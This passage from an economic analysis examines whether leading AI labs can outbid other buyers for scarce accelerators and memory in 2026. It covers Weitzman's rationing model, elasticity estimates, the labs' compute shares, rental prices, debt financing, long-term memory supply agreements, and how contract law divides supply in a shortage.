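where A and B are constants, ε is how much the consumer's need differs from the average, and λ is how much an extra dollar is worth to that consumer. A rich person has a low λ, so a high price deters them less. Weitzman took as ideal the division that would come about if everyone had the same income, and measured how far each system departs from it, using the average squared error.

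Giving everyone the same ration ignores differences in need, so its error is the variance of ε. Letting the price clear the market takes account of need but also lets in differences in wealth, so its error is B²p² times the variance of λ. Prices do better when

variance of ε > B²p² × variance of λ

Prices direct goods to the people who need them most when incomes are similar and needs differ widely, but mostly to the wealthy when incomes are very unequal and needs are alike. A higher price strengthens the case for rationing because the price appears on the right-hand side.

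A small example shows how a shortage can make the price system less accurate than equal rations. Let A be 60 and B be 1, and let needs be either 10 units above or 10 below the average. Let λ be 0.5 for the rich and 1.5 for the poor, with each combination of need and wealth equally common. At a price of 16, the average buyer gets 44 units. A poor buyer with high need gets 46 and a rich buyer with low need gets 42, so need still affects the allocation more than wealth does. If supply then falls by 18%, to 36 units each, the price must rise to 24. The rich buyer with low need now gets 38 units and the poor buyer with high need gets 34. The price system's error rises from 64 to 144, while the error of equal rations stays at 100.

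Weitzman's rations give every buyer the same amount, whereas equal-percentage cuts would leave a buyer that started with more chips still holding more. He also assumed that need and income are unrelated, which is doubtful for AI labs, since investors fund them partly because they expect their use of compute to be valuable. His result still explains why outbidding other labs doesn't prove that a lab has the most valuable use for the chips. An elasticity of 0.3 could come from high returns on compute or from easy access to capital.

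High returns on compute and cheap capital can both make a lab's demand less elastic, and they protect it equally well in a brief shortage, but the protection from cheap capital may end sooner. A lab that earns high returns can keep paying high prices as long as its customers do. One that relies on cheap capital could lose its protection as soon as investors become cautious, possibly in the middle of the shortage.

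Equal cuts would also be hard to maintain if buyers could resell what they received. Weitzman observed that letting people trade ration tickets makes both sides of each trade better off, but that the goods may then not go to those who need them most. Some compute customers already seem to make similar trades. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis heard of customers subletting parts of the clusters they had rented. If chip sellers imposed equal cuts and allowed resale, the labs could buy back much of what they had lost. The main difference from a price rise would be that smaller buyers, rather than chip makers, collected the scarcity payment. Weitzman warned that who receives this money might matter most in the comparison.

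### Nobody has measured the elasticities

There seems to be no published estimate of the price elasticity of demand for AI accelerators, either for the leading labs or for any other buyers. The closest studies measure related quantities, and their results don't all support the same conclusion.

The oldest study, *Price Elasticity in the Enterprise Computing Resource Market* (Jiang, Lee and Zomaya, 2016), covers ordinary business computing before the AI boom. It found that demand was extremely inelastic for buying and renting servers and modestly elastic for public cloud services. This fits the idea that different kinds of buyers respond differently to price. But a market in which IBM, Hewlett Packard and Dell dominated server sales is a poor guide to what a frontier lab would do in 2026.

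*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) gives a more recent estimate, for the output of AI models. It uses daily data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models and pay by the token, a short piece of text. Several companies often offer the same open model at different prices. When one of them raised its price by 1%, its token sales fell by about 1.1%.

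Although that figure is close to the 1.2 assumed for other buyers in the worked cases, the two aren't directly comparable, because some of the lost customers moved to another company running the same model. A chip shortage would raise costs for all of these companies at once, leaving customers with fewer alternatives, and Demirer and colleagues expect the elasticity of the whole market to be substantially smaller. Chips are also only part of the cost of a token, so a 10% rise in chip prices would raise token prices by less than 10%. Companies that serve open models may therefore be able to pass on much of the cost and keep buying chips, which would make them harder for the labs to displace.

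*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) provides the closest thing to a measurement for the labs themselves. It estimates how readily labs replace compute with researchers, or the reverse, when the relative cost of the two changes. The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

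The answer depended on the model's setup. In the basic version, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers was 2.58, which means labs can easily replace one with the other. Another version measured compute by how many experiments it could support near the scale of the largest models. In that version the elasticity was about zero, which means researchers cannot make up for missing experiments.

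These two estimates of the elasticity of substitution can be converted into rough elasticities of demand. If a lab wants to keep its total research effort constant, its elasticity of demand for research compute equals the elasticity of substitution multiplied by the share of research costs that goes to things other than compute. If that share is half, the two estimates become about 1.3 and zero. At 1.3, labs would be slightly more sensitive to price than the other buyers in the worked cases, so they would not be protected from the shortage. At zero, they would not cut their research compute at all.

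Whitfill and Wu caution that their data can support only limited conclusions. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Compute was also getting much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over most of the period, and labs may respond differently to a sudden price rise.

Recent market data can't settle the matter either. Labs bought more compute in early 2026 even as its price rose, because demand had surged. Anyone who looked only at prices and purchases would conclude that higher prices make labs buy more. Orders are also unreliable. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* points out that customers may order twice during a shortage. A good estimate would need records of what labs and other buyers actually received before and after a supply loss unrelated to demand.

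Forecasters can still do something useful without knowing either elasticity exactly. In the linear model, the division of chips depends only on the ratio between the two. Halving both would double the price rise but leave every buyer with the same number of chips. The labs' loss in a 20% shock is then:

| Other buyers' elasticity compared with the labs' | Labs normally buy 30% | Labs normally buy 80% |
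|---|---|---|
| 4 times as high | 6.5% | 12.5% |
| Twice as high | 11.8% | 16.7% |
| The same | 20% | 20% |
| Half as high | 30.8% | 22.2% |

The 2026 spending figures make the last row unlikely for labs that can raise more money, but they don't distinguish between the first two. If labs take 30% of the supply, their loss is nearly twice as large in one of those rows as in the other. If they take 80%, the gap is smaller, because even with a ratio of four their loss is still well over half of the full 20% cut.

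## Whether leading labs can outbid other buyers

How well leading labs can shield themselves from a chip shortage depends on how much they can pay and how much of the world's compute they already use. The larger their share, the less they gain by outbidding other buyers.

### How much compute is left to displace

No public register records who uses which chips, so Epoch AI estimates this indirectly. OpenAI has disclosed that the data centres it uses had 1.9 gigawatts of electrical capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this capacity into about 1.74 million H100 equivalents, using the mix of models Nvidia was selling and the power each server draws. A second estimate, based on OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion, is close at 1.64 million.

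The figure for Anthropic is less reliable because it starts from a memo about Anthropic's capacity that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its own investors. For Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, Epoch AI has to guess how Google and Meta divide their chips between frontier models and everything else.

| Lab | Millions of H100e, December 2025 | 90% range | Share if 16 million were running | Share if 12 million were running |
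|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% | 8% |
| xAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% | 5% |
| All five | 6.13 | | 38% | 51% |

The two share columns differ because chips take time to install. About 16 million of the H100e sold by the end of 2025 were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. On those assumptions, Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20% to 30% of operating compute, and that all five labs probably had less than half. The medians in the table come from Epoch AI's September update, which left the estimate for the three labs almost unchanged but put the five labs slightly above half if installation takes two quarters.

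Leading labs have less and less room to grow by displacing other buyers. In Epoch AI's illustration, two labs start with 20% of the world's compute and reach about 80% within five years. The five labs together start with at least 38%, so at the same growth rates they would reach 80% in about 2.6 years, by the middle of 2028. However, Epoch AI doesn't know how fast DeepMind's and Meta's frontier compute is growing.

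A group of buyers whose compute grows faster than the world total buys a larger share of new chips than it holds of existing ones. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic have 18 of the world's 100 units of compute, and a year later they have 72 of 300. They have bought 54 of the 200 new units, or 27%. If all five labs grew at that pace from a 38% share, they would buy 57% of the new units. With the previous section's elasticities of 0.3 for labs and 1.2 for other buyers, a 20% supply shock would cut the two labs' purchases by about 6%, and the five labs' by about 9%. For the next year or so, other users have enough compute for the labs to draw on, provided they would give it up.

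### Whether the labs can pay more

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Its compute spending is growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold. OpenAI plans to spend around $50 billion on compute in 2026.

Revenue has been growing even faster. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) puts the two companies' combined annualised revenue at $105 billion in August, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. In the previous section's first worked case, the labs had to spend 19% more in total to keep 93% of their planned chips. A 19% increase in Anthropic's third-quarter bill would be about $7.6 billion a year, or 11% of its revenue at that quarter's rate. The actual cost would be lower, because the company buys much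 of its compute at prices fixed in advance.

Renters of accelerators have already faced price rises on this scale. Epoch AI estimated that GPU rental prices rose about 30% between January and May 2026, and considered OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. By early September, the compute-trading platform Ornn put the rental price of the H100, a chip launched in 2022, at $3.28 an hour, up from $2.69 a month earlier. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026), a Korean news report, links the increase to companies that could not get enough newer chips and used older ones instead. At the start of October, the cloud company Nebius raised its hourly on-demand rates for four Nvidia chips by 17% to 21%, according to *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices* (Scott, 2026). The B200 rented for $6.75 an hour in early September, and *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls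 5.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026) put it at $9.52 on 28 November.

Individual price readings deserve some caution because sources measure different things. In mid-October an index of actual H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). A rise of a few per cent from one source to another may therefore mean nothing, but differences in measurement are unlikely to explain a rise of 40% in under three months.

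Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1 is the clearest case of a lab paying heavily for compute at short notice. If the $1.25 billion monthly fee covered only Colossus 1, Anthropic would be paying roughly $5.70 per H100e-hour, more than twice the one-year H100 rate in March. The deal also covers part of Colossus 2, so this is an upper limit. Anthropic has kept renting more compute from SpaceX, which now owns xAI. It will pay $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, once SpaceX delivers all the contracted capacity, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026).

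SpaceX had its own reasons to rent out Colossus 1. Constantin (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* that SpaceX had run into mismatched chips and communication delays between Colossus 1 and its other data centres. An owner that cannot use its machines well is easier to outbid, so the deal is weak evidence of what it would cost to displace a buyer whose chips are working well.

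*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's explanation for the loss from its securities filing of 2 November. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of spending on short-term compute, which "currently costs significantly more" than similar capacity on multi-year contracts, and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching programme. The $5.0 billion is about half of its compute spending for the quarter, if Epoch AI's total covers the same costs.

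Anthropic did not disclose how much more it paid. If the premium was 30%, it cost the company about $1.15 billion in three months, twice the operating loss. Short-term rentals usually cost more than long ones even when chips are plentiful, so scarcity does not explain the whole premium. Still, this is the best direct evidence that a leading lab will accept much higher prices, and a loss, to avoid going without chips.

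### Borrowing to buy chips

Lenders have also financed a lab's chips well before its revenue could pay for them. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a buildout that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Of this, $34.5 billion is for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems. Investors, led by funds run by the asset manager Apollo, lend the money to a company created for this one deal, which buys the systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders.

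If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the systems. The proceeds go to the lenders, and Broadcom covers any remaining shortfall on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported $29 billion. Investors who hold the other $4.5 billion are repaid last and have no guarantee, and they receive 8.5% interest. The largest guaranteed part, $24 billion, pays 5.75%, and the other $6 billion pays one percentage point above US Treasury yields. The 2.75-point difference saves the borrower $660 million a year on the $24 billion, although some of that reflects the order of repayment rather than Broadcom's guarantee.

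Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent the buildings and lease the capacity on to Anthropic, and Google bears part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. The lenders still see some risk. The $3.2 billion loan for Lake Mariner, one of the five sites, pays 7.75% interest despite Google's support.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute growth. That is convincing for planned growth, but less so for a sudden price rise. If the TPU systems had cost 28% more, as in the first worked case, the project would have needed about $9.7 billion of extra debt, more than twice what lenders supplied without a guarantee. Anthropic would then probably have needed a bigger guarantee from Broadcom. Broadcom has a good reason to guarantee a customer's debt when that helps it sell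 more TPUs, but in a severe shortage it could sell every TPU it made without taking the risk.

### Who gives way

Small renters paid SpaceX more per chip than the big labs did. Citing a SemiAnalysis note, Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* that until late November SpaceX charged $15 to $15.50 an hour for each Nvidia Blackwell chip in a small cluster, while Anthropic, Google and other large customers paid about $10 to $12. The labs got the lower price by renting far more chips, so they did not outbid the small renters in the ordinary sense.

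Large customers get discounts in most markets, but SpaceX cut its small-cluster price to about the bulk price as soon as the market cooled, which suggests that scarcity caused much of the gap between the two. Smaller companies therefore faced a larger price rise than the labs, and would probably have lost compute even if their demand had been just as elastic as the labs'. Some of them moved to older chips instead of leaving the market, which raised the price of four-year-old H100s.

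Leading labs would gain little compute by outbidding developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese open-model developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If Anthropic had taken all of their compute, its own would have grown by less than a tenth.

Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards of Epoch AI found that open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months since January 2026, slightly more than in October 2025, according to the June issue of *The Epoch Brief*. A chip shortage could have widened the gap, but so could many other factors. The gap is also a poor measure of how much compute developers were unable to get, because they can train on a stronger model's outputs. Epoch AI guesses that this may reduce the compute they need severalfold.

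Chinese developers also face restrictions unrelated to price. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia has been restricting the foreign cloud rentals through which Chinese companies reach its chips, and that a rack of B300s sells for $2.8 million on the black market. Anyone who measures displacement by comparing American and Chinese labs will mistake the effect of these restrictions for the effect of money.

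There seem to be no published figures on how much compute universities and independent safety researchers lost in 2026. A research group renting H100s at Ornn's price on a fixed grant would have got 18% fewer hours in early September than a month before. A shortage could therefore badly hurt safety research outside the labs, but these groups use so little compute that their cutbacks would free hardly any for the labs' largest training runs.

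Most of the displaced compute would have to come from much larger users. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute, and their frontier labs use roughly half of that. The other half runs recommender systems, advertising and Google's cloud business, which rents some of it to Anthropic. Together, all five labs and these other uses at Google and Meta still leave perhaps two fifths of the world's compute to other users.

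### Separating a shortage from a boom

The labs' share of compute rose while chips were scarce. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew from 386,000 to 1.74 million H100 equivalents during 2025, and Anthropic's from about 209,000 to 1.19 million. The world's stock only tripled, so the two labs' combined share of all the compute ever sold rose from about 9% to about 15%.

The shielding argument predicts this, but a boom in demand for the labs' products would produce the same result. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was twelve times that of a year earlier, and a company growing that fast would take a larger share of chips in any market. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand even with record capital spending.

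Leading labs' share of chips can rise during a shortage because they are shielded from it or because their demand grew faster than other buyers'. Comparing what each buyer received with what it would have bought without the shortage separates the two explanations. In an illustrative market, labs bought 30 units last year and others bought 70. This year the labs want 60 and the others want 90, but factories deliver only 120 units. If every buyer takes a 20% cut, the labs get 48 units and their share rises from 30% to 40%, entirely because their demand grew faster. If the labs instead get 56 units, their share rises to 47% and they lose only 7% of what they wanted. Only the second outcome shows shielding, but the labs' share is higher than last year's in both, so a comparison with last year isn't enough to identify it.

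Data on what buyers would have bought are mostly private, but researchers can instead study how purchases respond to a sudden change in supply that comes from outside the AI market. Such a change may now be under way. New American rules stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips in data centres in South-East Asia, and SemiAnalysis expects some of these chips to go to the United States instead. That would increase supply for American buyers for reasons other than their own demand.

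The elasticity model also applies when supply rises. If supply rises by 10% and labs normally buy 30% of it, labs with an elasticity of 0.3 would buy about 3% more and other buyers, with an elasticity of 1.2, about 13% more, so the labs' share would fall slightly. If the labs' share has been rising only because their demand is growing faster, and they respond to price like everyone else, the extra chips should not affect how fast it rises.

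Early signs are mixed. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply in recent weeks. Parekh reports that Ornn's price for the B300 has fallen 24% since mid-October, and that Anthropic will not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, which SpaceX is now offering to others at around $5 an hour. A buyer with inelastic demand would have little use for extra chips at a lower price, so Anthropic's decision fits the shielding argument. But the H200s are older chips that Anthropic may be replacing, and Elon Musk says Anthropic has told him it will very probably rent much more. The argument will also be harder to test in 2027, because JPMorgan expects shipments of AI chips to rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million, an increase that would far outweigh the effect of the new rules.

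### When the labs would lose the bidding

Google and Meta are the buyers best able to avoid being outbid by the labs. They can pay for chips from the profits of their existing businesses, and the recommender systems that use much of their compute help earn those profits. Worse recommendations would lose them money, so they will give up chips less readily than a small image-generation company will.

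Both companies also compete for rented compute. Meta signed large cloud deals with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave from late 2025. Google rents capacity from SpaceX for $920 million a month under an agreement that runs to June 2029. Anthropic's executives have said that their company's own agreement with SpaceX will not continue past mid-2027. If the price of compute doubled, Google could probably keep paying for longer than Anthropic.

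Some of the chips that Google and Meta buy go to their own frontier labs, so the leading labs as a group could still be shielded from a shortage even if OpenAI and Anthropic got a smaller share. That depends on how the parent companies use the chips. If they use them for advertising, frontier research as a whole loses chips to a richer industry, and the labs' pass-through ratio could exceed 1.

Falling token prices also put pressure on the labs' margins. Between late August and late November, by Parekh's figures, B200 rents rose 48% while the price of Anthropic's tokens fell 49%. A lab renting at market rates would have needed to serve about 2.9 times as many tokens per chip to keep the same ratio of revenue to compute costs. More efficient models may have provided much of that increase, but a lab can't count on similar gains in every shortage. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974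 million to a $567 million loss in a single quarter, despite a 47% rise in revenue.

A lab that spends more than it earns needs investors' money to keep bidding, and investors can lose confidence faster than a memory plant can recover. One day in late November, amid worries about a chip glut, shares in the cloud companies CoreWeave and Nebius both fell 11%. If investors pulled back, Anthropic would cut new purchases first. It would keep the TPUs it has already arranged, because lenders have committed the money and will release it in about 16 stages as the racks arrive.

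Whether a loss of investor confidence left leading labs short of chips would depend on how broad it was. If investors lost faith in AI as a whole, cloud companies would cut their orders too, prices would fall, and the shortage would ease. If they lost faith only in the labs that depend on outside money, Google and Meta would keep buying, chips would stay expensive, and those labs would go without.

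## What long-term contracts protect and what they block

A lab can outbid other buyers only for chips that sellers have not already promised to someone else. By late 2026 the big memory makers had committed much of their output for years ahead, and the labs had signed long-term contracts for computing capacity. How much a shortage hurts a lab therefore depends partly on the contracts it signed before the shortage began.

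### From the memory plant to the lab

HBM usually changes hands three times before a lab can use it. A memory maker sells it to a chip designer such as Nvidia, the designer sells finished accelerators to a cloud company, and the cloud company installs them and rents computing capacity to the lab. Google and Amazon design accelerators and also run clouds, so they largely skip the middle sale for their own chips.

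Each contract binds only the companies that signed it. Suppose a cloud company has agreed to provide a lab with 100,000 new accelerators in March and has ordered them from a designer. A fault at a memory plant then leaves the designer 20% short of HBM. Neither the lab nor the cloud company has a contract with the memory maker. Depending on how the designer and the cloud company divide the reduced supply among their customers, the lab might get 80,000 accelerators in March, or all 100,000, or none until the summer. Its contract may entitle it to compensation for a shortfall, but it would still lack the accelerators it needs for training.

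A lease on machines that are already running is much safer, because a fault at a memory plant does not affect them. Anthropic's lease of Google TPU systems began as the riskier kind, for machines not yet delivered, so a memory shortage would delay the racks even though the financing is in place.

Some labs are trying to deal more directly with memory suppliers. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the American companies in a set of planned deals with South Korean firms, announced in July and worth hundreds of billions of dollars. South Korea's chief presidential policy adviser, Kim Yong-beom, said the deals reflected a rush to secure reliable supplies of memory. A lab with its own memory would still need a chip designer to build it into accelerators.

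A secure supply of memory does not determine the number of accelerators either. SK Hynix said in October that some customers were moving from 12-layer to 8-layer memory stacks, which lets them build more accelerators from the same amount of memory (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). Each accelerator may then have less memory, so useful computing power may grow less than the number of chips.

### The memory agreements of 2026

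All three big memory makers now sign supply agreements that usually last five years. The terms below come mostly from their latest earnings calls. *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"* (권, 2026) covers Samsung's call, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"* (권 and 박, 2026) covers SK Hynix's, and *美光电话会* (鲍, 2026) covers Micron's. Samsung's price and prepayment terms are from its July call, which *三星电话会* (董) transcribes.

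| | Samsung | SK Hynix | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed so far | 10 large customers, 10 more in talks | 14 customers | 26 agreements |
| Share of output | 60–70% of 2030 capacity (target) | Over 50% of 2027 and 2028 capacity | Over 75% of 2027 output |
| Paid in advance | Amount confidential, about a quarter received by July | Deposits, amount undisclosed | $32 billion in commitments, mostly cash |
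| Price | Minimum price on mainstream products | Follows the market within an agreed range | Minimum and maximum in the largest agreements |

Press reports have overstated what the companies have signed. On 20 October, *Samsung secures its profits for the next 5 years amid AI boom* (Shaik, 2026) reported that Samsung had five-year contracts for 70% of its general-purpose DRAM and all of its HBM. Nine days later, Samsung described 60% to 70% as a target for 2030 that was coming within reach. It also said its HBM had sold out, but only for 2027.

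When SK Hynix says it has "effectively sold out" through 2029, it is counting both signed contracts and volumes it is still negotiating. Signed contracts cover a little over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. The company plans to keep long-term contracts at about that share and use the rest flexibly as the market changes, as 박 (2026) reports in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 물량 사실상 완판"*. Micron's 75% probably includes some shorter commitments, since the company expects its multi-year agreements to provide more than 35% of its revenue through 2030.

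The makers have mostly not named their customers. Samsung says it signed first with the five largest data centre operators. *삼성·SK·마이크론의 '메모리 5년 계약' 시대의 다른 셈 법* (박, 2026) reports the industry's guess that these are Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Broadcom may be among the next group. Micron's first 16 agreements are with four "very large" customers, three medium-sized ones and nine smaller ones from the car industry, according to the transcript of its June call (*MU Q3 2026 Earnings*, 2026). Fortune (2026) describes the four very large customers as hyperscalers, which is plausible, but Micron did not say so.

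It is unclear whether any leading lab has its own multi-year memory contract. Most labs probably rely on contracts that Nvidia, Google, Amazon or Broadcom hold.

Micron has given the most financial detail. By June its customers had agreed to provide $22 billion. S&P Global (2026) puts about $18 billion of that in cash deposits and $4 billion in letters of credit, which are banks' promises to pay. The $22 billion was a little over a fifth of the roughly $100 billion that the agreements guarantee Micron at minimum volumes and prices. The contracts are take-or-pay, so customers must pay for their memory even if they don't want it. Micron will return the deposits towards the end of the term. At Samsung, total customer advances rose 70.4% in the first half of 2026 (Wang, 2026, *Samsung advances jump 70% amid shift to long-term memory deals*).

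These agreements fix volume much more firmly than price. 박 reports that the parties usually renegotiate prices every six or twelve months. Micron's largest agreements cap the price of existing products at the market level of the second quarter of 2026, but Micron can negotiate a premium for new products. A new generation of HBM comes out every year or two, so a cap on today's product may not help an AI company for long. Micron already has agreements for most of its 2027 HBM, at sharply higher prices than in 2026.

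Price limits also make scarcity harder to see. Morningstar's *Samsung Electronics* estimates that Samsung's DRAM prices rose 30% in a quarter rather than the 40% it had forecast, and attributes the difference to the growing share of long-term agreements. Average prices would therefore understate what a buyer without a contract pays.

### When 70% of supply is already taken

Suppose factories were due to make 100 units of chips, with 70 under contract, and output falls by 20%. If the sellers honour every contract, 70 of the remaining 80 units go to contract holders. Everyone else gets 10 units instead of 30, a loss of two thirds. The pass-through ratio is 0 for the contract holders and 3.3 for the other buyers.

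The open-market price then rises much further than it would without contracts, because only the buyers of 30 units are cutting back. If they all have a constant elasticity of 1.2, the value the earlier examples used for ordinary buyers, the price rises to 2.5 times its starting level. The same 20% loss raised the price by only 28% when every buyer could respond.

Now suppose one of the buyers without a contract is a rich lab that had planned to buy 6 of the 30 units, with an elasticity of 0.3. The price rises to about 3.3 times its starting level. The lab gets 4.2 units, a loss of 30%, and pays 2.3 times its original budget for them. Its money still helps a great deal, since the other buyers without contracts lose 76%. But its pass-through ratio is 1.5, so a forecast of a 20% loss would be too optimistic. With no contracts in the market, a lab with the same elasticity lost about 7%.

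Signing contracts early limits how much a lab can lose in a shortage. If a lab planned to use 30 units and has contracts for 24, it can lose at most 20% of its plan, even if it buys nothing on the open market. In general, a lab's largest possible loss is the share of its plan that it has not contracted, as long as its suppliers deliver.

Contracts for ordinary memory also limit how far a memory maker can protect AI buyers by cutting supply to phones and PCs. In the earlier example, a maker that lost 20 wafers took them all from the 75 it used for other products. If 70% of those 75 wafers are under contract, 22.5 are free, just enough to cover the loss. At 75%, only 18.75 are free, and the maker has to cut HBM or break a contract. This is a realistic concern because Samsung's and Micron's long-term customers include phone or car companies as well as data centres. *Memory Companies Have Destroyed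 the Consumer Market* (Burke, Williams and Thang, 2026) quotes Samsung as saying it would keep enough capacity for customers without multi-year contracts, but breaking that promise would cost Samsung less than breaking a contract.

### When a seller cannot honour every contract

A fire or an earthquake can leave a seller with less to deliver than it promised. Many supply contracts have a force majeure clause, which lists events that excuse a party from meeting its obligations and may set out how the seller should divide what is left among its customers. The memory makers' clauses are confidential.

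When a contract does not cover a shortage, the default rule in nearly every US state comes from Section 2-615 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on the sale of goods. It excuses a seller when an event that both sides had assumed would not happen makes performance impracticable. If the event affects only part of the seller's capacity, the seller must divide its output among its customers in any way that is "fair and reasonable". The seller may set aside a share for regular customers who have no contract and for its own manufacturing needs, and must promptly tell each customer how much to expect.

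This rule works against price rationing. Under the code's official comments, a rise in cost alone does not excuse a seller, and when prices have gone up and the right division is in doubt, the seller should favour its contract customers and share supplies evenly among them, whatever price each one pays. A seller therefore can't properly put a lab ahead of the others because it offers double the price.

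This pushes the pass-through ratio towards 1, but how far depends on where the loss falls. Suppose three memory makers each plan to make 100 units and each have 70 of those under contract.

| | One maker falls to 40 units | All three fall to 60 units |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of total supply | 20% | 40% |
| Contract holders' loss, if affected makers serve only them | 43% at that maker, 0% elsewhere | 14% |
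| Contract holders' loss, if affected makers share among all regular customers | 60% at that maker, 0% elsewhere | 40% |

If a material shortage hit all three makers at once and they shared their output among all regular customers, every buyer would lose 40% and have a ratio of exactly 1, however much it could pay. A fire at one plant is more likely, and its effect on contract holders would depend on their supplier. Those who had signed with the affected maker would lose two or three times the percentage lost by the market as a whole. They would have to look for memory on the open market, where a lack of qualified alternatives could delay them further.

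In *Roth Steel Products v. Sharon Steel* (1983), a US federal appeals court enforced the rule against a steelmaker that had failed to meet its delivery obligations during the steel shortage of 1973 and 1974. The court refused to excuse the steelmaker, partly because it had accepted more orders than it could fill when a scarcity of raw materials was foreseeable. The court also found that the steelmaker had divided its supplies unfairly, because a subsidiary had received steel and resold it at premium prices. By the same reasoning, a memory maker that signs more contracts than it can fill in 2026, when a shortage is already expected, might struggle to use that shortage as an excuse in 2027.

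There seems to be no public record of a memory maker dividing HBM among AI customers under such a rule, so we can only guess how one would do it. Samsung would face an awkward choice between its customers and its own phones. Its mobile division lost 700 billion won in the second quarter of 2026 as memory prices rose, according to TechSpot's *Samsung is locking in five-year chip deals* (2026). The American rule would let Samsung include its own phones when dividing supply, within reason.

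American sales law may not apply to many of these deals, because they are between a Korean seller and a foreign buyer. The UN convention on international sales may govern them instead, unless the parties have opted out. The convention can excuse a seller, but it has no similar rule for sharing a reduced supply. Section 2-615 also doesn't usually cover a cloud company's contract with a lab, because renting out computing capacity is a service rather than a sale of goods. The lab therefore has to rely on the wording of that contract.

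A seller could also break a contract to sell to a higher bidder, but the damages it would usually owe remove most of the incentive. If the contract price is $100 and the market price is $250, a seller that diverts the unit gains $150 and owes the first buyer $150. The seller profits only if the contract caps its liability or the first buyer would rather keep a good relationship than sue.

### What the labs have committed to

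Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in its securities filing of 2 November. That would cover more than 22 years of compute spending at the third quarter's rate, but only about two and a half years if spending kept growing fourfold a year. The actual schedule will differ from both because the contracts have their own dates and some of the money is for things other than compute.

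Anthropic owes that total if its suppliers fulfill their contracts, but the commitment can't secure chips that haven't been made. It does give suppliers a strong reason to fill Anthropic's orders before those of customers who might not buy again.

Anthropic is also an example of how quickly a growing lab can need more compute than it has under contract. Short-term compute made up about half of its compute spending in the third quarter, even though it had multi-year deals with several cloud companies. Suppose a lab signs for all 24 units it expects to need, and demand for its products then raises its needs to 36. It has to find the other 12 on the open market, while a slower-growing rival that signed for the same 24 units would still be fully covered. Fast growth therefore leaves a lab more exposed to a shortage, even if it was among the first to sign.

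Some of the labs' deals also end soon. Anthropic expects its agreement with SpaceX to end by mid-2027, in the middle of the period when Samsung and Micron expect memory to be scarcer than in 2026. A lab whose contract ends during a shortage has to compete for new capacity as a late bidder again.

Large commitments also carry risk. Anthropic's commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. If its growth stalled, fixed payments would leave it less cash to bid for extra chips, and it might have to ask suppliers to change the terms.

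### How price comes back in

If its contract allows subletting, a company that rents accelerators at an old price of $2 an hour can make $3 an hour by subletting them when the market price is $5. It gives up that profit if it runs a low-value job on them instead, so it has the same reason to economise as a buyer without a contract.

If companies could resell chips without restrictions or added costs, contracts would hardly affect who ended up with them. In the first worked case of the elasticity model, the labs would still lose only about 7% of their chips even if other buyers held every contract, because those buyers would sell to the labs once the price rose far enough. The contracts would determine who collected the extra money from the higher price. This assumes that the labs could pay that price, and that gaining or losing a valuable contract would not change how much compute a company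 wanted.

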